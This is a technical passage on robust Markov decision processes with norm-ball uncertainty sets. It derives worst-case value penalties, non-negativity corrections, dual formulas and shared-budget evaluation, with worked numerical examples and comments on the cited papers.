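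In the two-state process with the uniform policy, a discount factor of 0.5 and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the values of the two states always differ by 1, so $\kappa_2(v)$ is about 0.707. The penalty per step is $0.5\times0.1\times0.707\times0.707=0.025$, and the value of each state falls by 0.05. The adversary changes every row from $(0.5,\,0.5)$ to $(0.45,\,0.55)$, which is a valid distribution. The table compares the losses under the two kinds of ball, before and after adding 10 to every reward.

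| Ball of radius 0.1 | Unrestricted, original rewards | Unrestricted, 10 added | Zero-sum, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0.071 | 1.02 | 0.025 |
| $p=2$ | 0.103 | 1.91 | 0.05 |
| $p=\infty$ | 0.167 | 3.50 | 0.1 |

The difference is larger over long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a Euclidean radius of 0.005, each state's value falls by about 0.25, compared with 16.6 under the unrestricted ball.

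The zero-sum condition also fixes the example with two absorbing states. Both states have the same value, so the centred norm is zero and the formula gives the correct value of 2 instead of 1.559.

### Transitions that must stay impossible

A zero-sum ball can still give positive probability to transitions that are impossible under the nominal model. In a grid world, for example, the adversary could send the agent across the grid in one step. Kumar and colleagues therefore also require the error to be zero wherever the nominal probability is zero.

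The derivation of the centred norm still works, but only the possible next states enter it. If $N(s,a)$ is the set of states with positive nominal probability after action $a$ in state $s$, the norm becomes

$$\kappa_q^{sa}(v)=\min_{\omega}\Big(\sum_{s'\in N(s,a)}|v(s')-\omega|^q\Big)^{1/q},$$

with a maximum instead of the sum when $q=\infty$. The centring constant now depends on the state and action. For a 1-norm ball, the penalty uses half the range of the values that the process can reach in one step. An action with only one possible next state has no transition penalty at all.

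The appendix of the 2023 paper by Kumar and colleagues gives two inconsistent versions of this quantity. One sets the values of the forbidden states to zero before applying $\kappa_q$ to the whole vector. The other, a formula for the half-range, excludes the forbidden states, as the constraints imply. Suppose the possible next states have values 10 and 9 and a third state is forbidden. The correct half-range is 0.5, but including a zero for the forbidden state gives 5. The zero also makes the penalty depend on the reward scale again.

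When the actions share a budget, Kumar and colleagues assume that the forbidden states are the same for every action at $s$. The penalty then still splits into a policy norm and a centred norm. If the forbidden states differ between actions, dividing the budget as before gives

$$\gamma\beta_s\Big(\sum_a\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,\kappa_q^{sa}(v)\big]^q\Big)^{1/q},$$

which does not split. In a grid world, where each action may lead to different neighbouring squares, this is the formula to use.

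Forbidding a transition assumes that it cannot happen, and an estimated probability of zero is not enough to justify that assumption. A transition with probability 0.05 has about a 28 per cent chance of never appearing in 25 visits. If it leads to a very bad state, the penalty that forbids it leaves out the outcome that matters most. The restriction is safe when the rules of the system exclude the transition, as the movement rules do in a grid world.

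### When the closed form is exact

Neither restriction prevents negative probabilities. Kumar and colleagues' definition of the uncertainty set requires a radius small enough to make every perturbed matrix valid, so they also make a radius assumption, although they say they do not need the one made by Derman and colleagues.

The most that a zero-sum error can subtract from one entry is $\beta\,\kappa_q(e)$, where $e$ is a vector with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. If $n\ge2$ entries may change, this amount is $\beta/2$ for $p=1$, $\beta\sqrt{1-1/n}$ for $p=2$ and $\beta$ for $p=\infty$. All perturbed rows are valid exactly when every nominal probability that may change is at least this large. The largest valid radius is therefore between one and two times the monotonicity bound from the unrestricted ball. It is still zero if the ball can change entries whose nominal probability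 is zero, so a positive radius requires forbidding those transitions.

For the closed form to be exact at a particular value function, it is enough that the worst row for that function is valid:

- With $p=1$, the highest-valued state must have a nominal probability of at least $\beta/2$. If several states tie for the highest value, their combined probability counts.
- With $p=2$, each state above the mean $\omega$ must have a nominal probability of at least $\beta\,(v(s')-\omega)/\kappa_2(v)$.
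- With $p=\infty$, a probability of at least $\beta$ for every state in the top half is sufficient.

An analyst can therefore solve the program with the closed form and then check the solution. If all the constraints hold with equality and every worst-case row is non-negative, the solution is also the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator over valid matrices, and is therefore the exact robust value, even if other errors in the ball would produce negative entries.

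When the check fails, the closed form is too pessimistic. Suppose the next states have values 10, 4 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, and the 1-norm radius is 0.4. The nominal expected next value is 2.3. Half the range is 5, so the closed form gives $2.3-0.4\times5=0.3$. To reach 0.3, the adversary moves 0.2 from the first state to the third, which makes the row $(-0.15,\,0.45,\,0.7)$. The unrestricted ball gives $-1.7$, although no next state has a negative value.

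Because of the negative entry, the closed form is also no longer monotone in the next-state values. If the best next value rises from 10 to 11, the closed form falls from 0.3 to 0.15, although a better outcome should not lower the policy's value.

Allowing negative entries gives the adversary more choices, so any error makes the computed value too pessimistic. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, use this lower bound for an arbitrary norm, with the dual norm of the centred values as the penalty. For a 1-norm that weights the error at state $s'$ by $w(s')$, the dual norm is the largest value of $|v(s')-\omega|/w(s')$.

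### Moving probability from high values to low values

For the 1-norm, the exact worst case comes from a short procedure. Moving an amount $\delta$ of probability from one state to another changes two entries by $\delta$ each, so it uses $2\delta$ of the budget. The adversary can therefore move $\beta/2$ in total:

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Take probability from the highest-valued state until its probability reaches zero, then from the next highest, and so on.
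3. Give everything to the lowest-valued state, and stop after moving $\beta/2$ or when no other state has any probability left.

In the example, the adversary can move 0.2 of probability. It takes all 0.05 from the state with value 10 and the remaining 0.15 from the state with value 4. The row becomes $(0,\,0.3,\,0.7)$, so the exact worst case is 1.2. The closed form was too low by $0.15\times(10-4)=0.9$ because that 0.15 was counted at value 10 instead of 4.

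In *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) track the worst-case transition row as the radius grows from zero. In one of their examples, the next states have values 4, 3, 2 and 1 and probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The expected next value starts at 2.6 and falls by 1.5 per unit of radius until the first state has zero probability. It then falls by 1 per unit, and later by 0.5.

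| 1-norm radius | Exact worst case | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.8 | 1.0 | $-0.1$ |

At a radius of 1.8, all the probability is on the state with value 1, and a larger radius changes nothing. The closed form keeps falling at its initial rate, so it is exact only until the highest-valued state's probability reaches zero.

Ho and colleagues note that procedures for the plain 1-norm already existed, and they extend the method to weighted 1-norms, where the lowest-valued state need not receive all the probability that is moved. Moving probability from state $i$ to state $j$ now uses $w_i+w_j$ of the radius per unit moved, so the adversary looks for the largest drop in expected value per unit of radius. In their second example, the values are 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weights are 1, 1,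 2 and 2. The adversary first moves probability from the state worth 2.9 to the state worth 0.9, which lowers the expected value by 1 per unit of radius. Moving it to the state worth 0 would lower the expected value by only 0.967, because that state has twice the weight. Once the state worth 2.9 is empty, the adversary moves the same probability from the state worth 0.9 to the state worth 0, so a state can receive probability at one radius and lose it at a larger one.

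For an infinity-norm ball, each probability may change by up to $\beta$. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) describes, for costs, a similar procedure that Behzadian, Petrik and Ho developed in 2021. With rewards, the transfers go in the opposite direction. The adversary again takes probability from the highest-valued states and gives it to the lowest-valued ones, but no state can gain or lose more than $\beta$, so several low-valued states may receive probability. In the resulting row, each entry is unchanged, shifted by exactly $\beta$, or at 0 or 1, with at most one exception where the transfers ran out partway.

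For the row $(0.05,\,0.45,\,0.5)$ and an infinity-norm radius of 0.1, the third state's probability rises by 0.1. The first state's probability can fall by only 0.05 before reaching zero, so the second's falls by the other 0.05. The worst row is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.6)$, with an expected next value of 1.6.

A Euclidean ball has no such fixed-size transfers, but this row is small enough to solve by hand. With a radius of 0.2, the closed form gives a first probability of about $-0.1$. Setting that entry to zero uses part of the budget, and the rest moves probability from the second state to the third. The worst row is about $(0,\,0.340,\,0.660)$.

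| Ball | Unrestricted | Zero-sum closed form | Valid rows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$, radius 0.4 | $-1.7$ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| $p=2$, radius 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| $p=\infty$, radius 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

### Lowering the values instead of correcting the row

The exact worst case also has a dual form, which changes the value function instead of the probabilities. Clavier and colleagues show that, for one state-action pair,

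$$\min_{P}\ \langle P,v\rangle=\max_{\mu\ge0}\ \Big[\langle P_0,v-\mu\rangle-\beta\,\kappa_q(v-\mu)\Big],$$

where $P$ ranges over the valid rows in the ball and $\mu$ has one non-negative entry per next state. One direction takes a single line. For any valid $P$ in the ball and any $\mu\ge0$,

$$\langle P,v\rangle\ \ge\ \langle P,v-\mu\rangle=\langle P_0,v-\mu\rangle+\langle P-P_0,v-\mu\rangle\ \ge\ \langle P_0,v-\mu\rangle-\beta\,\kappa_q(v-\mu).$$

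The first inequality holds because $P$ has no negative entries, and the second is the bound for zero-sum errors. By convex duality, some $\mu$ attains equality. Setting $\mu=0$ recovers the closed form, which confirms that it is a lower bound.

The best $\mu$ lowers the values only of states to which the worst row gives no probability. Lowering such a value reduces the nominal term a little, but it can reduce the spread of the values much more. For the 1-norm, the best $\mu$ cuts off all values above a common level $h$. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives this from a lemma by Iyengar. It measures the ball by total variation distance, which is half the 1-norm. With a 1-norm radius, the formula is

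$$\min_P\ \langle P,v\rangle=\max_{\min v\le h\le\max v}\Big[\sum_{s'}P_0(s')\min\{v(s'),h\}-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(h-\min v\big)\Big].$$

Raising $h$ increases the first term at a rate equal to the nominal probability of the states with values above $h$, and increases the penalty at the rate $\beta/2$. The best level is where the first rate falls below the second. In the worked row, the probability above $h$ is 0.5 when $h$ is between 0 and 4 and 0.05 when it is between 4 and 10, while $\beta/2$ is 0.2, so the best level is 4. The truncated values are $(4,4,0)$ and the formula gives $2.0-0.2\times4=1.2$, as before. The truncation level is the value of the last state from which the sorting procedure takes probability.

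For a Euclidean ball, $\mu$ does not cut the values at a common level. In the example with radius 0.2, it lowers the first value from 10 to about 3.11, which is below the second value of 4.

*Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms* (Clavier, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends the dual approach to weighted $p$-norms and other general norms. The penalty again measures the spread of the values, now in the dual of the chosen norm.

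### Shared budgets need a separate correction for each action

When the actions at a state share a budget, every action's row must be valid separately. Let $g_a(\xi)$ be the lowest expected next value after action $a$ if its row has radius $\xi$. The adversary chooses the shares by solving

$$\min_{\beta_a\ge0}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,g_a(\beta_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|(\beta_a)_a\|_p\le\beta_s .$$

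For the 1-norm, each $g_a$ is piecewise linear, with slopes that flatten as the radius grows. The adversary can therefore allocate its budget one piece at a time, always to the action for which $\pi(a\mid s)$ times the current slope gives the steepest fall. Because this requires the worst case at every radius, the method of Ho and colleagues records the whole path.

Clavier and colleagues state a dual for this case with a single vector $\mu$ for all actions and a penalty of $\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q\,\kappa_q(v-\mu)$. A single $\mu$ prevents negative entries in the policy's average row, but not in the rows of individual actions. Suppose the policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, action $a$ always leads to a state worth 0, and action $b$ always leads to a state worth 1. With a Euclidean budget of 0.2, their formula gives an expected next value of 0.4. To reach this value, the adversary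 would have to lower the probability of reaching the better state by 0.1 under both actions, although this probability is already zero under $a$. If both rows must be valid, the adversary can only change the row of $b$, and the worst case is about 0.429.

The exact dual uses a separate vector $\mu_a$ for each action:

$$\max_{\mu_a\ge0}\ \Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\langle P_0(\cdot\mid s,a),v-\mu_a\rangle-\beta_s\Big(\sum_a\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,\kappa_q(v-\mu_a)\big]^q\Big)^{1/q}\Big].$$

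For a deterministic policy, only one action matters and the two formulas agree.

### All three restrictions give convex programs

The choice of restriction matters most when each state has only a few possible successors. Suppose the values in a large grid range from 0 to 10, the 1-norm radius is 0.1, and a square has four neighbours worth 2.2, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.0, each with probability 0.25. The nominal expected next value is 2.1. The zero-sum closed form subtracts 0.5, because it uses the range of values over the whole grid. If the adversary may move the agent anywhere but must keep the row valid, it shifts 0.05 from the best neighbour to a square worth 0, and the loss is 0.11. If it may only change the probabilities of the four neighbours, the loss is 0.01.

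Under each of the three restrictions, the set of allowed rows does not depend on $v$, so the constraints still define a convex set, even when some rows contain negative entries.

For a solver, a variable $t$ again replaces the norm, with a free variable $\omega$ and the condition $\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q\le t$. For $p=1$, this condition is $\omega-t\le v(s)\le\omega+t$ for every state. The dual form of the exact worst case fits into the same program. The maximum over $\mu\ge0$ is on the right-hand side of an upper bound on $v(s)$, so the bound holds if some $\mu\ge0$ satisfies it, and the solver can choose $\mu$ together with $v$.

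The table gives the worst expected next value for one state-action pair. All three programs are linear when $p=1$ or $p=\infty$ and second-order cone programs when $p=2$.

| Restriction on the errors | Worst expected next value | Exactness | Extra variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to zero | $\langle P_0,v\rangle-\beta\,\kappa_q(v)$ | exact if the worst row has no negative entries, otherwise too low | one $\omega$ and one $t$ for the whole program |
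| Sum to zero, and impossible transitions stay impossible | $\langle P_0,v\rangle-\beta\,\kappa_q^{sa}(v)$ | the same, but only against models without new transitions | one $\omega$ and one $t$ for each state-action pair |
| Sum to zero, with no negative probabilities | $\max_{\mu\ge0}\big[\langle P_0,v-\mu\rangle-\beta\,\kappa_q(v-\mu)\big]$ | exact at every radius | $\omega$, $t$ and a vector $\mu$ for each state-action pair |

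For $p=\infty$, each norm condition also needs auxiliary variables for the absolute values. Replacing $\kappa_q$ with $\kappa_q^{sa}$ in the last formula, or running the sorting procedure on only the possible next states, forbids both new transitions and negative probabilities.

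## The worst-case model, and error budgets shared across states

The closed form for zero-sum balls gives the robust value but not the transition matrix that produces it. That matrix has a simple structure, which reduces evaluation to one equation in one unknown. This structure also helps with some error budgets shared across states, for which the program with a separate constraint for each state is too pessimistic.

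### One direction for every state

Let $v$ be the robust value for zero-sum balls, and suppose the radii are small enough for every perturbed row to be a valid probability distribution. In each row, the adversary chooses the error within the radius that lowers the expected value of $v$ the most. This problem differs between rows only in the radius, so the worst errors are all multiples of one vector.

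Write $-k$ for the worst error in a ball of radius 1. The entries of $k$ sum to zero, its $p$-norm is 1, and $\langle k,v\rangle=\kappa_q(v)$. Its positive entries belong to the states that lose probability. With $p=2$, for example, $k$ is the vector of deviations from the mean value, divided by $\kappa_2(v)$. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that $k$ is the gradient of $\kappa_q$ at $v$ and write the worst rows as

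$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)-\beta_{sa}\,k\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\cdot\mid s,a)=P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)-\beta_s\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\|\pi_s\|_q}\Big)^{q-1}k .$$

The first formula is for separate budgets and the second for a budget shared by the actions at a state. Averaging over the policy's actions gives, in both cases,

$$P^\pi=P_0^\pi-b\,k^\top,$$

where $b(s)$ is $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\beta_{sa}$ for separate budgets and $\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q$ for a shared one. The matrix $b\,k^\top$ has rank one, because each of its rows is a multiple of $k$. The states differ only in how much probability moves, not in where it comes from or where it goes.

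This structure requires the plain zero-sum ball. If impossible transitions must stay impossible, each row has its own set of next states and therefore its own direction. In a grid world, for example, the adversary moves probability from the best neighbouring square to the worst, and these differ from square to square. The structure also fails when the adversary reduces a next state's probability to zero in one row but not in another. Kumar and colleagues say they generally ignore the non-negativity constraints in practice, and concede the set may then include absurd models.

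For sa-rectangular sets, the rank-one form holds for balls of any norm, since the problem is still the same for each row up to scale. Kumar and colleagues leave open which other convex sets have this property.

### The value under the worst model

Let $v_0$ be the policy's nominal value, and let

$$w=(I-\gamma P_0^\pi)^{-1}\,\gamma b .$$

The entry $w(s)$ is the policy's value from $s$ with the discounted radii $\gamma b$ as rewards. It measures how much transition uncertainty the policy encounters in the nominal process.

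Under the worst model, the value satisfies $v=r_0^\pi+\gamma P_0^\pi v-\gamma b\,\langle k,v\rangle$. Solving for $v$ while treating the number $\langle k,v\rangle$ as known gives $v=v_0-\langle k,v\rangle\,w$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $k$ then determines that number:

$$\langle k,v\rangle=\frac{\langle k,v_0\rangle}{1+\langle k,w\rangle},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=v_0-\frac{\langle k,v_0\rangle}{1+\langle k,w\rangle}\,w .$$

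This is the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a matrix inverse after a rank-one change, applied to $I-\gamma P^\pi$. It requires only the nominal inverse.

The direction $k$ still depends on the unknown $v$, but we can eliminate it. Since $\langle k,v\rangle=\kappa_q(v)$, the robust value is $v_0-xw$ for the number $x$ that solves

$$x=\kappa_q(v_0-x\,w).$$

Robust evaluation therefore requires solving two linear systems, for $v_0$ and $w$, and one scalar equation. If the rewards are also uncertain, $v_0$ becomes the robust value under reward uncertainty alone.

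The scalar equation has exactly one solution. For any zero-sum vector $k'$ with $p$-norm at most 1, $1+\langle k',w\rangle$ cannot be zero, because $I-\gamma P^\pi$ would then be singular, which is impossible for a valid transition matrix. It equals 1 at $k'=0$, so by continuity it is positive for every such $k'$. Its smallest value is $1-\kappa_q(w)$, so $\kappa_q(w)<1$. A change in $x$ therefore changes the right-hand side by less than it changes the left, and bisection finds the solution. For $p=2$, squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $x$.

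In the two-state process with the uniform policy, a discount factor of 0.5 and a Euclidean radius of 0.1 in each state, $b(s)$ and both entries of $w$ are about 0.0707. Subtracting the same amount from both values does not change their spread, so $x=\kappa_2(v_0)\approx0.707$. The loss in each state is $0.707\times0.0707=0.05$, as before.

The scalar equation matters more when some states are better estimated than others. Suppose state 1 has no transition uncertainty and state 2 has a radius of 0.2. Then $w$ is about $(0.035,\,0.106)$, and the equation becomes $x=0.707+0.05x$, so $x\approx0.744$. The robust value is about $(1.474,\,0.421)$, and the return falls by 0.0526. Using the nominal spread of 0.707 in place of $x$ would give a fall of only 0.05. The actual fall is larger because the adversary sends the process more often to state 2, the only state whose transitions it can change.

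Kumar and colleagues also use the formula to find how often the policy visits each state under the worst model. In this example, the expected discounted visit counts change from $(1,\,1)$ to about $(0.947,\,1.053)$. The total stays at 2 because $k$ sums to zero. The policy earns 1 per visit to state 1 and nothing in state 2, so its return is about 0.947.

### One reward budget for the whole process

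So far, each state has had its own budget. Now suppose that the transitions are exact and the reward errors of all state-action pairs together lie in a single $p$-norm ball of radius $\alpha$. The adversary can then make a large error in one state only by making smaller errors elsewhere.

Since the return is linear in the rewards, with the occupancy measure $\mu^\pi$ as its weights, its minimum over the ball follows directly from the support function:

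$$\min_{\|r-r_0\|_p\le\alpha}\langle\mu^\pi,r\rangle=\langle\mu^\pi,r_0\rangle-\alpha\,\|\mu^\pi\|_q .$$

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, derive this formula and the rewards that attain it,

$$r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\|\mu^\pi\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

The adversary lowers rewards most where the policy goes most often. With $p=1$, it can use the whole budget on the most visited state-action pair. With $p=\infty$, the uncertainty set is rectangular, and the adversary lowers every reward by $\alpha$.

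In the two-state process, the occupancy measure of the uniform policy is 0.5 on each of the four state-action pairs, so its Euclidean norm is 1. A shared Euclidean radius of 0.2 therefore lowers the worst-case return by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, and the worst model reduces each of the four rewards by 0.1. The smallest s-rectangular set that contains this ball gives each state its own radius of 0.2, which increases the loss to 0.283. The smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the ball lets all four rewards fall by 0.2 at once, which increases the loss to 0.4.

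The gap widens with the number of states. If a deterministic policy spends equal time in 100 states, the shared Euclidean ball lowers its worst-case return by one tenth as much as the hull does. Gadot and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the robust Bellman operator gives the hull's value, so this method does not reflect the smaller reduction under the shared ball.

But these comparisons hold the radius fixed. If each of the four rewards can independently be wrong by up to 0.1, the smallest shared Euclidean ball that contains all these errors has radius 0.2. For the policy that always takes action $a$, the worst-case loss is 0.283 with this ball, compared with 0.2 with the exact box of errors. A shared ball is less pessimistic only if there is reason to believe large errors do not occur everywhere at once.

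When states share an error budget, the worst-case rewards also depend on where the process starts. If it starts in state 1, the policy visits state 1 more often, and the adversary lowers the rewards there by more. Starting from either state, the norm of the occupancy measure is about 1.118, so the worst-case values of the two states are about 1.276 and 0.276. Their average is 0.776, below the worst-case return of 0.8, because no single reward function is worst for both starting states. The evaluation must therefore compute the worst-case return directly instead of building it from the states' worst-case values.

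### Shared transition budgets are hard in general

Sharing transition budgets also has a statistical justification. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) point out in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that, with enough data, the smallest confidence sets for the transition probabilities are ellipsoids that link the states. Replacing such an ellipsoid with a rectangular set means protecting against models that the data make unlikely.

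Evaluation over such sets is much harder than with uncertain rewards, because the return is not linear in the transitions. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case value of a stationary policy passes a given threshold, even if the uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. As Li and colleagues explain, it follows that no general algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the number of correct digits, unless P = NP. At best, the running time could be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so each additional digit would multiply the work by a fixed factor.

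The theorem is about polyhedra in general, so some special cases may be easier. A single norm ball around the whole transition table is a natural candidate.

### Splitting a shared ball into rectangular ones

In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study the set of all transition tables whose rows sum to one and whose total error has $p$-norm at most $\beta$. They assume $\beta$ is small enough for every table in the set to be valid.

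The adversary first divides the budget, giving each state-action pair a radius $b_{sa}$ with $\|(b_{sa})\|_p\le\beta$, and then chooses the errors in each row within that row's radius. Once the division is fixed, the rows are independent, so the set of errors still allowed is an sa-rectangular ball. The shared ball is the union of these rectangular balls over all divisions, so its worst return is the lowest of their worst returns.

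For each division, the worst model has the rank-one form. The Sherman–Morrison formula then expresses the loss in terms of the nominal model alone. Let $w_b$ be the vector $w$ for the division $b$. The worst return is the nominal return minus

$$\lambda^*=\max_{b,\,k}\ \frac{\langle\mu_0,w_b\rangle\,\langle k,v_0\rangle}{1+\langle k,w_b\rangle},$$

where $b$ ranges over the non-negative divisions and $k$ over the zero-sum vectors with $p$-norm at most 1.

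The adversary must trade off the three quantities in the formula. It tries to make $\langle\mu_0,w_b\rangle$ large by placing the budget in states the policy visits often, and $\langle k,v_0\rangle$ large by moving probability from states with high nominal values to states with low ones. It also tries to keep $\langle k,w_b\rangle$ small by sending the process towards states where the adversary has more budget to use.

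For a small radius, the denominator is close to 1 and the first two quantities separate. Since $\langle\mu_0,w_b\rangle=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,b_{sa}$, the best division gives

$$\lambda^*\approx\gamma\,\beta\,\|\mu^\pi\|_q\,\kappa_q(v_0).$$

This is the penalty for a shared reward ball with $\gamma\beta\,\kappa_q(v_0)$ in place of the reward radius. In the two-state process with a shared Euclidean radius of 0.1, the approximation gives $0.5\times0.1\times1\times0.707\approx0.03536$, and the exact loss is about 0.03538. The adversary allocates about 0.052 per action to state 2 and about 0.048 per action to state 1. The rectangular hull, with a radius of 0.1 in each state, gives a loss of 0.05.

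### Finding the worst division of the budget

The maximum of a ratio is awkward to compute directly, so Kumar and colleagues test trial values of the loss. The loss exceeds $\lambda$ if some $b$ and $k$ make the numerator larger than $\lambda$ times the denominator. For a given $b$, the best $k$ turns an inner product into a centred norm, so the test is whether

$$F(\lambda)=\max_b\ \kappa_q\big(\langle\mu_0,w_b\rangle\,v_0-\lambda\,w_b\big)$$

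is greater than $\lambda$. If it is, the true loss is larger than $\lambda$, and otherwise it is not. Each test halves the interval that contains $\lambda^*$.

The paper's lemma states the test with the inequality reversed, although the algorithm uses the right direction. The paper also replaces the centred norm with the $q$-norm of the deviations from the mean, which is correct for $p=2$ but not in general. For example, for the values $(10,4,0)$ and $p=1$, the largest deviation from the mean is 5.33, whereas $\kappa_\infty$ is 5, so the replacement can overstate the loss.

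Each test still requires maximising over $b$. The function to maximise is convex in $b$, so an ordinary convex solver, which minimises convex functions, cannot do this. How hard the maximisation is depends on the norm.

For $p=1$, a convex function on the set of divisions reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner other than zero gives the whole budget to one state-action pair. The best $k$ is also at a corner, with entries $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. So some worst model changes a single row, by moving $\beta/2$ of probability from one next state to another. One can try every such change, using the ratio to compute each loss without solving a new linear system. With a shared radius of 0.1, the worst change in the two-state process moves 0.05 from state 1 to state 2 under one action in state 2. It lowers the return by 0.0127, about half the 0.025 loss for the hull. The same change in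 state 1 would lower it by 0.0123.

*Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, presents a polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for this 1-norm case and describes it as the first of its kind.

For $p=2$, the problem in the earlier version of the paper is to maximise the Euclidean length of $Ab$, for a known matrix $A$, over vectors $b$ of length at most $\beta$ with no negative entries. Without the sign condition, the maximum would be $\beta$ times the largest singular value of $A$, which standard software computes. To satisfy the condition, the paper takes the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, sets their negative entries to zero, rescales them and keeps the most promising one. It proves that the squared length found this way is at least half of its true maximum.

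The sign condition is unnecessary. If $b$ has negative entries, the table $P_0-b\,k^\top$ still lies in the shared ball, because its distance from $P_0$ is $\|b\|_p\|k\|_p\le\beta$. Allowing negative entries therefore gives the adversary no new models and does not change the result of testing whether the loss exceeds $\lambda$. So for $p=2$, computing the largest singular value answers every test exactly, and bisection finds the worst return to any accuracy in polynomial time.

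For $p=\infty$, every entry has its own limit, so the shared ball is already sa-rectangular. For other values of $p$, the method assumes that some other routine can solve the inner maximisation.

In experiments with $p=2$, Kumar and colleagues compared four ways to estimate the loss: bisection with the eigenvector shortcut, SLSQP (a general-purpose local optimiser from SciPy) applied to the ratio, sampling random transition tables, and sampling random rank-one changes. With eight actions and equal computing time, bisection found much larger losses than either kind of sampling. SLSQP did slightly better on average but sometimes stopped at a very poor local solution.

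Apart from numerical error, none of these methods can overstate the loss, so a larger estimate is closer to the true worst case. The higher average from SLSQP means that the eigenvector shortcut missed part of the worst-case loss. In a separate test on matrices of different sizes, the shortcut also found lower maxima than the SciPy optimiser: 4.45 compared with 4.46 for 10 variables, and 16.44 compared with 17.19 for 100. A robustness guarantee based on the shortcut would therefore report a worst case that is better than the real one.

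### Why the hardness result does not apply

The proof by Wiesemann and his co-authors encodes an integer program, which asks for zeros and ones that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Each unknown becomes a transition probability between 0 and 1, and the inequalities become the constraints of the uncertainty set. A very large reward helps push the probabilities to 0 or 1. The difficulty comes from the many inequalities, each of which can link many states.

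Only one constraint links the states in a shared ball. Kumar and colleagues note that, for $p=1$, the corresponding integer programs have a single inequality with equal coefficients, and that sorting the costs solves them. For finite $p>1$, the ball is not a polyhedron, so the construction does not apply. This removes one proof of hardness but does not show that the problem is easy. The evidence that it is easy comes from the explicit algorithms for $p=1$ and $p=2$.

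The assumption of a small radius matters just as much. In the hard instances, the uncertain probabilities can range from 0 to 1, so the non-negativity constraints are active. In the shared ball, the adversary can use the whole budget on any one row, so the smallest nominal probability in the process limits the radius. As with separate balls, a single transition with nominal probability zero forces the radius to zero. The tractable case therefore covers only small errors in processes where every state can follow every other. For larger radii or sparse transitions, the non-negativity constraints matter again, the worst rows no longer share a direction, and the guarantee for the algorithms above no longer holds.

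### Searching general sets

For a general convex set, Li and colleagues represent the transition table with a vector of parameters and search over those parameters. They derive the gradient of the policy's cost with respect to the parameters, much as reinforcement learning algorithms compute gradients with respect to a policy.

Following the gradient alone can end at a local optimum. Li and colleagues' first method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each step so that the search can escape local optima, and moves the parameters back into the set whenever they leave it. They prove that the method solves the evaluation problem to global optimality. They describe it as inefficient, as the hardness theorem would suggest, but in their experiments on rectangular sets its running time was competitive with that of leading deterministic gradient methods.

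The second method is deterministic and faster but only approximate. It chooses the adversary's transitions by adapting conservative policy iteration, an algorithm for ordinary decision processes that changes the policy in small steps. The error bound grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. For rectangular sets, the method reaches any accuracy $\varepsilon$ in a number of iterations proportional to $|\mathcal S|^2/\varepsilon^2$.

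An approximate search can still be useful alongside the rectangular hull, because any model in the set gives an upper bound on the worst-case return and the hull gives a lower bound. In the two-state process with a shared Euclidean transition radius of 0.1, the hull gives 0.95, and the model that divides the budget equally gives about 0.965. The worst-case return here almost equals the upper bound.

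## Choosing the policy: when randomising helps and why convexity is lost

So far, the policy has been fixed and only the model uncertain. The same penalties can also help choose a policy, because they show how a state's worst-case value depends on the action probabilities there. With norm balls, one can find the best probabilities at a single state almost by hand. Finding a whole policy and its robust value in one program is harder, because the feasible set is no longer convex.

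### The best action distribution at one state

Fix a value function $v$ and a state $s$, and let $Q(a)=r_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ be the nominal value of action $a$. If the actions share zero-sum balls, the worst-case update is the average of these values minus $\sigma\|\pi_s\|_q$, where $\sigma=\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\kappa_q(v)$ is a number that does not depend on the policy. The best action distribution therefore solves

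$$\max_{\pi_s}\ \langle\pi_s,Q\rangle-\sigma\|\pi_s\|_q .$$

The first term favours the best action, and the second favours spreading probability over several actions. Kumar and colleagues solve the problem with a Lagrangian, extending a result by Anava and Levy for $p=2$.

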